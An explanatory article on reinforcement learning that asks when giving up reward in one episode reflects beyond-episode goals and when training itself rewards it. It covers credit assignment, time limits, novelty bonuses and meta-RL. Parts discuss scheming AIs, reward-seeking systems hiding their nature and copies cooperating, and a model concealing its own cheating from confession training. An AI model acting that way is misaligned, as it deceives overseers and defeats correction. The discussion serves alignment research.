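# When training rewards giving up reward in one episode for the sake of later episodes

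## Episodes, rewards and the inference from sacrifice to goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Designers usually divide the agent's experience into episodes, which are stretches of interaction treated as one unit, such as a game or a conversation. Sometimes a trained agent takes less reward in one episode than it could have, and a later episode goes better as a result. This behaviour can suggest that the agent has a goal that extends beyond the episode, but it is much weaker evidence about the agent's goals when the training setup rewards it. Some setups do so, often without their designers intending it.

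### The parts of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgements, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *actions* are turning the heater on and off. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here +1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action or, more often, to a probability for each possible action. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off more or less at random. Each *update* adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and over many episodes the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

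A heater takes time to warm a room, so it would make little sense to judge each action only by the reward of the same instant. Training therefore aims at a sum of rewards, the *return*. For an episode of $T$ steps it is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that scales rewards down the later they come. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is *myopic*. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average.

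In this formula, the end of the episode is where the sum stops. This causes no problem if the way one episode ends doesn't affect how the next begins, as textbooks generally assume. That assumption fails if, for example, the thermostat's designers call each day an episode but nobody resets the room at midnight. Suppose also that the heater has no power for the first two hours of the day. A thermostat that heats the room to 75°F late in the evening then gives up reward before midnight but earns some afterward, as the room cools back through the rewarded range. This is *reward sacrifice*, which means choosing an action that earns less in the current episode than another available action would, but brings a benefit in a later episode. This behavior alone wouldn't show that the thermostat has long-term goals, because the sum used to update it may have continued past midnight.

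### The inference and its second premise

With a more capable agent the temptation to skip that question is greater. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The agent gave up reward in its current episode, and a later episode benefited.
2. Nothing in training paid for this: no update or selection step passed the later benefit back to the agent.
3. So the agent has a goal that reaches past the episode.

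An agent that plays badly also gets less reward than it could, so the first premise requires two further conditions. The agent must be able to take an action that gives more reward now, and passing up that action must lead to a gain later. An experimenter can usually check both conditions by building the choice into the test. The second premise is about how the agent was trained, so observing the finished agent cannot settle it.

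The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a small game in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. He calls this scheming, and the length of an episode matters a great deal to his argument. In the game, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The designers call a day an episode. An agent that always takes earns 1 a day, while one that always gives earns 10 a day from the second day on but passes up an extra 1 every day.

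The agent could be trained in two ways. In the first, the updates credit today's choice with both today's and tomorrow's reward. Giving is then worth 10 and taking is worth 1, so the agent learns to give as it would learn anything else. In the second, the updates credit today's choice only with its effect on today's reward. Taking then beats giving by 1, whatever happened the previous day, so the updates should push the agent towards taking. If it keeps giving anyway, its behaviour looks the same as in the first case but needs a different explanation, and a goal that extends past the day is a serious candidate. Carlsmith concludes that until we know which time horizons a given training process rewards, it is hard even to argue about whether a model's goals extend past the episode, because we don't know how long the relevant episode is.

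Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only the best explanation of the sacrifice, and others remain possible. Many agents sometimes act at random to explore, so a single sacrifice may be due to chance. A habit left over from earlier training could also produce the same choice. It is much harder to explain a sacrifice in these ways if it recurs whenever the later gain is large and disappears when the gain does.

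### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit that the designers have decided to call an episode, typically with reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's interaction with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of later consequences to which the training updates are causally sensitive. If what happens in the hour after a model acts can influence the updates it receives for that action, the incentivized episode includes that hour. If nothing after that hour can influence them, the incentivized episode ends there, and training does not push the model to take anything later into account.

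He illustrates the upper limit with a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. No update in the run could have depended on anything that happened after it finished, so the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, though it may well be far shorter.

"Causally" is doing real work in the definition. The action has to come first, then its consequence, then an update that depends on the consequence. Suppose a human rater gives a high score today to advice that looks likely to help the user next month. The rater is predicting next month, and Carlsmith chooses not to count predictions, so the incentivized episode doesn't stretch to a month. (Nor is this a case of reward sacrifice, since the model that gives the far-sighted advice collects its reward at once.)

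The two kinds of episode often coincide. Designers tend to pick units that end with a reward and a reset of the environment, and in many tasks an action in one unit has no obvious way of affecting the next. But this depends on the setup, so someone has to check it in each case.

A chatbot conversation shows how the two can come apart, and in both directions. Most people would call the conversation the episode. In the standard form of training on human feedback, though, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode. The prompts come from a dataset, and the model's response has no influence on which prompt comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an outline with the same shape for ChatGPT: the model responds to a prompt, the company rates the response, and an update makes highly rated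 responses more likely. Under a scheme that rates each response alone, a clarifying question early in a conversation gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible three turns later. The incentivized episode is then shorter than the conversation. (Developers can also train on whole multi-turn conversations, which lengthens it.)

An episode can also be longer than one conversation. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and compares the results, including usage patterns. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users of one candidate version, HH, were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. These rates depend on whether users start later conversations.

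Suppose one candidate model answers each question completely, while another holds a little back and suggests picking the subject up again tomorrow, which lowers its ratings somewhat but brings more people back. Updates on individual responses would work against the second model. But a company would favour it by repeatedly keeping whichever candidate had the better return rate and building the next version from it. The reporting does not show that HH made such a sacrifice. Users preferred its responses and also returned to it more, so it may have given up nothing. A launch decision is also a much coarser influence than a long series of updates. Still, the case shows that the next day's outcome could affect which model was kept, and someone who looked only at the response ratings would have missed this.

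A *beyond-episode goal* is a goal about outcomes later than the incentivized episode, regardless of what the designers call an episode. If a chatbot aims to have the user return tomorrow, that is a beyond-episode goal when training only rated single responses, but it falls within the incentivized episode when training also selected models based on next-day returns.

Agents could in principle acquire such goals without any direct pressure. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes or over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training, and the model might end up with the longer-term one because it is in some sense simpler. He compares this with evolution, which has had only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion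 years from now, yet some people care about what happens then. Carlsmith concedes that the definition is imprecise in borderline cases, and at least one reader of his report has called the whole concept confused.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The second premise, that nothing in training "paid for" the sacrifice, is loosely worded. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of learners whose behaviour changes the data they later encounter, offers more precise terms. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

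Their example is a system that recommends articles and scores points for predicting what users will click. Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, so there is an incentive to raise the score by driving the difficult ones away. A myopic algorithm, whose updates ignore how its recommendations change the future audience, may leave that incentive hidden. An outer loop, a slower process that compares several such systems after a while and copies the best, may reveal it. The system might still not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away is too hard or because another way of improving the score is more rewarding.

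These distinctions rule out two shortcuts in the inference from sacrifice to goals. One is to argue that training taught sacrifice because sacrifice would have raised total reward. In the game of daily gifts, giving brings in more over the long run under either way of training. The incentive to give is therefore present in both cases, and we can't infer from it which lesson the updates taught. The other shortcut is to argue that training can't have encouraged the sacrifice because an earlier agent from the same training never made it. That agent may have been too small, trained too briefly, or unlucky. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues built simple environments in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They found that even some learners set to ignore later reward came to make the sacrifice.

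The definition of "revealed" depends only on what a learner would end up doing, not on why. Suppose the model that was trained on ten-minute windows and came to want coins over all time never had a chance during training to trade coins now for coins later, but makes that trade when offered it afterwards. Read literally, the definition implies that the incentive was revealed to the model, even though no update depended on coins collected after the ten minutes. The second premise needs a narrower concept, a *supplied incentive*, meaning a gain from reward sacrifice that the training updates or selection steps passed on to the agent. To find out whether there was one, the experimenter has to trace how later rewards reached the agent.

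### Why the source of a sacrifice matters

The difference affects how dangerous an agent is likely to be. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI systems that care only about reward in the present episode with systems that care about reward across episodes, for instance for every copy that shares their weights. The first kind has nothing to lose from being found out and withdrawn, since it places no value on future episodes. The second kind has reason to hide what it is, and its copies have reason to cooperate. The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that near-future systems that seek reward will be the first kind and a 45% chance that they will be the second, based far more on argument than on measurement.

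The post also describes how a language model might make a sacrifice that training doesn't reinforce. Some developers train a model to confess. After a task, in a separate episode, it earns reward for an honest account of what it did. If the model cheated on the task, a full confession earns the most reward in the confession episode, but it may lead the developers to close the loophole, which would reduce reward in later tasks. A model that keeps quiet gives up reward now and protects reward later. If the updates credit the confession only with its own score, they discourage silence. Carlsmith argues more generally that until a model understands how its training works, training penalises long-range goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward within the (incentivized) episode. If a model still stays silent after plenty of such training, its silence needs explaining, because the training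 discouraged it. If the updates did pass later task rewards back to the confession, they would have taught the model to stay silent.

The remedies differ too. A developer who finds that training rewarded giving up reward in one episode for the sake of later ones can remove that incentive from the next training run by resetting the environment, changing which rewards count towards which actions, or no longer choosing models on their return rates. These changes help little if the agent acquired its longer-term goal from training that never rewarded one. The developer would then have to find out how goals learned on short episodes come to extend beyond them. Carlsmith suggests training models on episodes of different lengths to see how far ahead their goals extend.

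## Which later rewards an update credits to an action

Training can teach an agent to give up an earlier reward for a later one only if three conditions hold. The agent's earlier action has to affect the later reward. That reward has to enter an update, or a selection step such as a choice between candidate models. And the update has to credit the reward to the earlier action, not only to what the agent was doing when the reward arrived. Researchers call the rule that determines which actions get credit for a reward *credit assignment*.

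If any condition fails, training provides no incentive. If somebody returns the thermostat's room to 60°F every midnight, overheating it in the evening cannot affect the next day's reward. If the next day's readings go only into a test report, they never enter an update. Credit is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook, because a reward can enter an update without counting for the action that caused it. In Carlsmith's game of daily gifts, the gift of 10 enters tomorrow's update regardless, but it reinforces giving only if it also enters the update for today's choice. When all three conditions hold across an episode boundary, the boundary is *leaky*.

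### The incentive in the game of gifts

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, adjust the policy directly. For each action the update is in essence

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The return $G$, compared with a baseline $b$, determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline is usually an estimate of the return expected in that state, so an action that did better than expected becomes more likely. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) use an update of this form in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* and stress that the choice of return largely determines the kind of algorithm that results.

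To apply it to the game, let $c_k$ be 1 if the agent gives on day $k$ and 0 if it takes. The day's reward is

$$r_k = 10\,c_{k-1} + (1 - c_k),$$

which is 10 if yesterday's agent gave, plus 1 if today's agent takes. If the return stops at the end of each day, then $G_k = r_k$, and giving instead of taking changes it by −1. The 10 goes into $G_{k+1}$, where it counts for or against tomorrow's choice.

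Now let the return run on:

$$G_k = r_k + g\,r_{k+1} + g^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

The *cross-episode discount* $g$ is the factor by which reward one episode later shrinks when the update credits it to an earlier action. Giving now changes the credited return by $-1 + 10g$, so it pays as soon as $g$ exceeds 0.1. (This assumes that tomorrow's choice doesn't depend on today's. If agents who receive a gift are somewhat more likely to give, the amounts grow, but over a long series of days the threshold stays at 0.1.)

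$g$ usually follows from the ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, which applies at every step, and the number of steps between the choice and its later effect. Few designers would set it by hand. Suppose the return continues past midnight and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the gift arrives 100 steps after the choice, $g$ is about 0.37 and giving earns the higher return. If it arrives after 230 steps, $g$ is just under 0.1 and taking earns more. The same code can therefore reward the sacrifice in short episodes and penalise it in long ones.

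The last day is different, because no later day remains in the sum. Suppose training adds up reward over $K$ days with $g = 1$. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe objectives of this shape, which add the returns of several episodes on one task. An agent that can tell which day it is should give on every day but the last, when giving changes the return by −1 as before. An agent that can't tell has to use one rule for all $K$ days. On $K-1$ of them giving gains 9 and on one it loses 1, so the average effect per day is

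$$\frac{9(K-1) - 1}{K} = 9 - \frac{10}{K}.$$

That is 4 for two days and 8 for ten days. The agent learns to give, even on the last day, although the updates never credited giving on that day with any later reward.

That last gift, seen alone, would be evidence of a goal extending past the trial only if the agent could tell that the day was the last. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how knowing the remaining time changes what an agent can learn. In one of its toy problems, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it receives a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn this, but the best available rule for one that doesn't is never to jump, so it misses a reward of 1 at the end of every episode. Pardo and colleagues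 also trained a simulated hopping robot to cover as much ground as it could before a time limit. Given the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, in what they call a "photo finish". The fall that followed would have ruined any continuation, but nothing after the limit counted.

Updates can also credit a computation for its later effects without calculating an explicit return. Carlsmith mentions the training of language models to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a transformer, the usual architecture, what the network computes at one position also feeds into its predictions at later positions, and the updates adjust the earlier computation for its effect on the later errors. Training can therefore favour a computation that makes the next prediction slightly worse and several later ones better. If each token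 is treated as an episode, these updates assign credit across episodes.

### Whether lucky days reinforce giving

Carlsmith cites a test by Krueger and colleagues in which simple policy-gradient agents with per-day credit learned to take. He compares such algorithms to causal decision theory, which credits a choice only for what it causes. But he worries about the case where an agent thinks there is an even chance that yesterday's agent left it a gift. On a day with a gift, the agent earns far more than it expected, and the update strengthens whatever it did that day. Since gifts come from agents that give, these updates might end up reinforcing giving.

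The worry goes away once the sum also includes the unlucky days and the days when the agent takes. If the agent gives half the time, the average reward is 5.5, which can serve as the baseline. Four cases are equally likely, and the last column shows how far each update moves the policy towards giving (in log-odds, with $\alpha = 1$).

| Yesterday | Today | Reward | Reward minus baseline | Push towards giving |
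|---|---|---|---|---|
| gave | gives | 10 | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| gave | takes | 11 | +5.5 | −2.75 |
| took | gives | 0 | −5.5 | −2.75 |
| took | takes | 1 | −4.5 | +2.25 |

The top row is the case Carlsmith worried about, and it reinforces giving. But a gift from the day before also reinforces taking, and slightly more strongly. The four pushes average −0.25.

The same thing happens at any rate of giving. Let $p$ be the probability that today's agent gives and $q$ the probability that yesterday's did. If today's choice is independent of yesterday's, giving earns $10q$ on average and taking earns $10q + 1$. The expected push towards giving is

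$$p(1-p)\big[\,10q - (10q + 1)\,\big] = -p(1-p).$$

The inherited 10 cancels, and so does the baseline. What remains is the 1 that the giver passed up.

This result holds on average, but a short training run can depart from it because single pushes in the table are around ten times the size of the average push. Over 100 days collected with the same policy, the average push has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the effect itself, so a fair number of such batches will move the agent towards giving by chance. Over 10,000 days, the standard error falls to 0.025. A baseline that took the gift into account would remove this noise by subtracting the 10 on the days it arrived.

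A correlation between neighbouring days' choices that the update ignores is more serious, because more data won't correct the resulting error. Suppose a bug makes the agent use the same random numbers on two neighbouring days, so that it always makes the same choice on both. The agent then inherits 10 whenever it gives on the second day and nothing whenever it takes. Giving appears to earn 10 and taking 1, although giving still lowers that day's reward by 1.

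Old data can have the same effect. Imagine a store of experience, half of it from a period when the agent gave on 90% of days and half from a period when it gave on 10%. Within each period the choices are independent, but in the pooled data they are not, since a day of giving probably comes from the generous period. On days when the agent gave, the previous day's agent had also given 82% of the time, against 18% on days when it took. The average reward for giving is then 8.2 and for taking 2.8. An update that treated the pool as fresh experience would push the agent towards giving. It is possible to restore the cancellation by reweighting each recorded action according to how likely the current policy is to take it, compared with the policy that took it at the time. (Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of what each action is worth, can go wrong in a related way, as it did in a similar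 game run by Krueger and colleagues.)

In these cases, giving still does not raise the expected return under per-day credit. The data mislead the learner about what giving causes, so the updates push towards giving anyway. Someone who checked only that the return stopped at midnight would not find out why.

### Value estimates at a time limit

The calculations so far used rewards that the agent actually received. Many algorithms cut the sum short and put a guess in place of the rest. After $n$ steps the return becomes

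$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n v(s_{t+n}),$$

where $v(s)$ is the learner's own estimate of the return still to come from state $s$. This is *bootstrapping*. It speeds up learning, but it raises an awkward question about the end of an episode, namely whether to include the estimate $v$ for the state in which the episode stopped.

When an episode stops, the usual estimate of the reward still to come depends on why it stopped. If the robot fell over or the game was won, no more reward can follow, so the estimate should be zero. Programmers call this *termination*. If time ran out on a task that could have continued, they call it *truncation*, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the learner should keep the estimate. Otherwise it would treat a good position as worthless just because the time limit fell there. Keeping the estimate made a large difference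 in their tests. A hopping robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

At every cut-off, this agent forgoes the extra distance that a last-moment dive would bring. Staying upright does nothing for the next episode, because the environment resets after the limit, though the agent looks as if it is acting for that episode's sake. The update credited staying upright with reward from an imagined continuation of the old episode. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode leaves out predictions, and $v$ is a prediction. On his terms, that episode can therefore remain 200 steps long even though training favours behaviour suited to a much longer stretch.

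If nobody resets the environment, each episode starts in the state where the last one ended, so the next episode really is a continuation. Suppose midnight is treated as a time limit in the game of gifts, and the last observation of the day shows whether a gift is waiting for tomorrow. With experience, the estimate $v$ becomes 10 higher when a gift is waiting. Giving today then changes the return by $-1 + 10\gamma$, which is 8.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bootstrapped estimate therefore introduces a cross-episode discount of 0.99, even if the designers never wrote a sum over several days. If the last observation didn't show the gift, $v$ would be the same after giving as after taking, and giving would again return 1 less than taking.

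Leaving $v$ out at the time limit doesn't remove every distortion, because $v$ still enters the updates within the episode. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, standing still gave 0, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The agent's input didn't include the time remaining. In a cell two moves from the larger goal, their formula gives a learned value of about 31, an average over visits with enough time left to reach the goal and visits without. With one step left, the agent still moved, though it couldn't reach the goal in time. It lost 1 in the current episode with no benefit to a later one. Pardo and colleagues note that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, avoids this particular distortion because it uses complete returns instead of estimates.

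### What current software does

For years, much of the available code handled time limits incorrectly. OpenAI's Gym, a standard interface between learning programs and their environments, used a single signal, "done", for the end of an episode, whether the episode had terminated or been truncated by a time limit. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that most users treated all endings alike. In July 2022 it checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known form of Q-learning, and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Gym version 0.26 replaced "done" with separate signals for termination and truncation, and all versions of Gymnasium have kept them. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* now tells programmers to bootstrap on truncation but not on termination.

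Some other libraries have followed, but not all. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* checks whether a time limit ended the episode and, if so, adds the discounted value of the true last observation to the final reward. On GitHub, a contributor to an implementation of PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, pointed out that it did not distinguish time limits from other endings and proposed a corrected version in a separate file.

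The newer behaviour is right for most purposes, but it can let credit cross a boundary between episodes that an experimenter wants to keep. Code that mistakes a time limit for a true ending gives actions no credit for rewards after the limit. Correct code adds an estimate of those later rewards, which can include the next episode's reward if nobody resets the environment. An experimenter who wants no credit to pass from one day to the next should therefore mark midnight as a termination and, as the Farama Foundation advises for tasks with a built-in time limit, show the agent how much time remains.

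Programming errors can also let credit cross the boundary between episodes. To save time, training programs often run many copies of an environment at once and restart each copy as soon as its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains that in one of Gymnasium's restart modes, "same-step", the observation returned at the end of an episode already belongs to the next one, and the program has to get the true last observation from elsewhere. (PyTorch provides a component that puts the final observation back.) A program that used the returned observation at a time limit would bootstrap from the start of the next episode. With a proper reset, this mistake would add much the same amount whatever the agent had done, but in the game of gifts it would reward giving.

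pseudo-rnd-thoughts' *The Value of Autoresetting*, a blog post on these restart modes, warns of a further slip. PPO usually judges an action by combining the surprise at that step with the surprises at later steps, each scaled down by a constant factor. The calculation runs backwards through the recorded data and has to start afresh at every episode boundary. If it doesn't, surprises from the new episode flow back into the old one. With the post's example settings the factor is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, so an unexpected gift of 10 tomorrow would add about 9.4 to the credit for giving today. (A gift that the value estimate already expected would add nothing, because it would be no surprise.) The omission of a single multiplication in the code would thus be enough to turn a loss of 1 into a gain of more than 8.

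### Novelty rewards that continue after "game over"

Some designers deliberately let credit cross the boundary between episodes. In games where points are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find any, so researchers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes this bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random settings, and the other trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the first one's output. The bonus is the size of the second network's error, which is large on screens unlike those the agent has seen before.

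They did not end the return from this bonus when the game ended. They give the example of a player, Alice, who tries a dangerous manoeuvre because it may lead to a secret room. If her future return dropped to zero at "game over", she would be too cautious. Her real loss from failing is the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) adopts the same rule for agents trained on curiosity alone. For them, death becomes "just another transition", to be avoided only when it is dull. The study also uses this rule because a signal marking the end of an episode can reveal information about the game's real reward.

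Burda and colleagues kept the usual cut-off for points in the game itself. Their learner therefore estimates two values, one for points up to the end of the game and one for novelty with no such limit, and adds them. This can reward an agent for sacrificing points. Suppose that staying alive would bring 5 more points over the next 300 steps but nothing new, while a fresh game would offer novelty worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.99 for novelty, a delay of 300 steps shrinks the 8 to about 0.4. The update then favours ending the game at once, for 8, over playing on, for at most 5.4. Training would thus reward the agent for behaviour that, judged by score alone, gives up points for the sake of its next game.

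In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for its sparse rewards, agents trained on novelty alone found more rooms when the novelty return continued past the end of each game, and one run reached 21. When Burda and colleagues added the game's points to the reward, the longer novelty return still led to more rooms, by a smaller margin, but the average score was about the same.

They did not extend the points in the same way because an agent that found some easy points near the start of a game could collect them, get itself killed, and repeat the cycle for ever. Each early death would give up any points left in that game, but the easy points in the next game would make up for the loss.

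An agent may not learn to give up reward now for more later, even if its updates credit later rewards to earlier actions. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors and only four keys, and each key works once. To get through the last two doors, an agent has to leave two easier ones shut, though opening those would earn points immediately. These choices all occur within one game, so no episode boundary prevents the later reward from being credited to them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely discovered this strategy, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make it try.

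## Training on trials of several episodes

An agent in an unfamiliar maze, game or website can usually do better later if it spends its first attempt finding out how things work. Meta-reinforcement learning, or *meta-RL*, trains agents to do this. The designers give the agent many tasks, with several episodes on each, and add the rewards from all of a task's episodes into a single return. The updates therefore credit early actions with rewards from later episodes, as the designers intend.

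### Memory that outlasts the episode

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) defined a *trial* as a series of episodes on one fixed task. Each trial starts with a newly drawn task, such as a maze with a new layout, and each episode starts with the agent back at a starting position in the same maze. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step. It keeps that state from one episode to the next and loses it when the trial ends. At every step it also receives its last action, the reward and a signal of whether the episode has ended.

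Learning then happens at two speeds. Training updates change the network's weights slowly, over many trials, to raise each trial's total discounted reward. Within a trial, a trained agent's weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through what it remembers. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call RL² the first landmark among methods that learn to learn through memory.

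The reset between episodes prevents an action in the first episode from affecting the second in the way the thermostat's late heating affected the next morning. The action can affect the second episode only through the agent's memory, by changing what the agent knows when that episode begins. If an experimenter erased the memory at that point, giving up reward early could no longer increase reward later, even though the return still covered the whole trial.

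Exploring means giving up reward only when the action the agent would learn most from differs from the one that earns most now. In one of Duan and colleagues' tests, the agent searches a maze for a target, earning 1 for reaching it and losing 0.04 for each step. They describe the best strategy as searching efficiently in the first episode and walking directly to the target in the next. An efficient search is also the quickest way to find the target the first time, so the agent gives up little or no reward by exploring.

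Their simplest test, the *multi-armed bandit*, contains many such choices. It is a row of slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying 1, and each pull can count as an episode. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained agent collected 83.5 on average. A greedy strategy, which always pulls the arm with the best estimated chance, collected 77.1. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's chance evenly between 0 and 1, and the greedy estimates start from that assumption, so no strategy with the same record of past pulls has a higher expected reward on the next pull. The trained agent must therefore have gained most of its advantage by sometimes pulling arms that looked worse and using what it learned.

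### Early episodes that do not count

When the return covers the whole trial, a bad first episode still lowers it. Some designers remove that cost. Beck and colleagues write the general objective with two numbers, the trial length $H$ and the number $K$ of exploration episodes at the start whose rewards don't count:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=K+1}^{H} R_n\Big].$$

Here $R_n$ is the return of episode $n$, and the average is over both tasks and chance events. With $K = 0$ every episode counts, as in RL², while with $K = H-1$ only the last one does. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. When every episode counts, an agent may do worse in early episodes if what it learns raises the total return, whereas an agent scored only on the last episode can explore "without consequence" before it.

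Suppose a trial of the game of gifts lasts five days and the first three don't count toward the return. Giving on day 3 adds 10 to the reward on day 4, and the 1 that the agent gives up isn't counted. Days 4 and 5 work as before, so giving on day 4 raises the return, but giving on day 5 doesn't. On days 1 and 2, the agent's choice doesn't affect any counted reward. An observer who recorded every reward would see the agent sacrifice reward on day 3, but its training never treated that as a loss. If the agent also gives on days 1 and 2, it may do so by chance or from a habit learned on days 3 and 4, when giving raises the return.

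### A language model with three attempts

Language models can keep their memory as text. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on this in their method, LaMer, described in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on trials of up to three attempts at the same task. The tasks included MineSweeper, on a six-by-six board with three hidden mines; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent had to buy a product that matched a description.

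A success earns a reward of 10 and ends the trial. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, a short account of what went wrong with a plan for the next attempt. It then restarts from the same initial state, with its earlier moves and reflections added to its input. Each action gets credit for the remaining reward in its own episode and for the rewards of later episodes, with a cross-episode discount of 0.6. Writing a reflection earns no immediate reward. Jiang and colleagues train the reflection on the next episode's reward, so the model learns to write useful reflections only because credit carries across episodes.

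Like LaMer, the strongest baseline was trained with GiGPO, a policy-gradient method, but it credited each action only with reward from the same episode. For each task, it learned from 24 separate attempts, while LaMer learned from eight trials of up to three attempts each. The table shows how often each agent succeeded within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | Discounted success |
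|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 0.60 |
| MineSweeper | single-episode | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 0.54 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 0.79 |
| Webshop | single-episode | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 0.74 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 0.50 |
| Sokoban | single-episode | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 0.43 |

The last column applies LaMer's discount to these results. A success on the first attempt counts in full, one on the second counts 0.6, and one on the third counts 0.36. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the success rates within one, two and three attempts, the discounted success is

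$$p_1 + 0.6\,(p_2 - p_1) + 0.36\,(p_3 - p_2).$$

For LaMer on MineSweeper this gives 0.441 + 0.134 + 0.029, or about 0.60. (Multiplying by 10 turns it into reward. The calculation leaves out any discounting within an episode.)

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent succeeds less often on the first attempt but earns more reward under the objective it was trained on. With a cross-episode discount of 0, only the first attempt would count, and the baseline would lead by 7.9 points on MineSweeper. The two agents break even at a discount of about 0.36 on MineSweeper and 0.33 on Webshop. The discount of 0.6 is well above both, so gains in later attempts outweigh the weaker start.

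The baseline in the table had no memory of its earlier attempts, which may have put it at a disadvantage. When Jiang and colleagues let it see them, its success within three attempts on MineSweeper rose to 60.4%. Memory can't help on a first attempt, so its first-attempt success should stay near 52.0%. Even if all its later successes came on the second attempt, its discounted success would be only about 0.57.

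LaMer's objective never makes it worthwhile to fail on purpose. An agent that is sure to succeed now gets full credit for doing so. If it fails instead, the best it can hope for is a success on the next attempt, worth 0.6. What can pay is a lower *chance* of success now in return for a better chance after a failure. If $p$ is the chance of success on the first attempt and $V$ the discounted success of the remaining attempts once the first has failed, the total is

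$$p + 0.6\,(1-p)\,V.$$

On MineSweeper, $V$ is about 0.48 for LaMer and 0.06 for the baseline. Of the games that LaMer's agent lost on the first attempt, it won about 40% on the second, while the baseline won about 6%. LaMer's agent can therefore accept a lower $p$. But this objective would not explain the agent turning down a success that it knew it could have.

These results don't establish that LaMer's agent gave up any reward on its first attempt. It had less practice at first attempts, with eight per task in each update against the baseline's 24, and that alone could make it worse at them. On Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole board, it was slightly better than the baseline on the first attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with another model, Llama 3.1-8B, LaMer's agent won 47.7% of first games of MineSweeper against the baseline's 39.1%. To demonstrate a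 sacrifice, one would have to show that the agent passed up moves with a better chance of winning the current game in favor of more informative ones. This could be checked in MineSweeper, since there are only 7,140 ways to place three mines on 36 cells.

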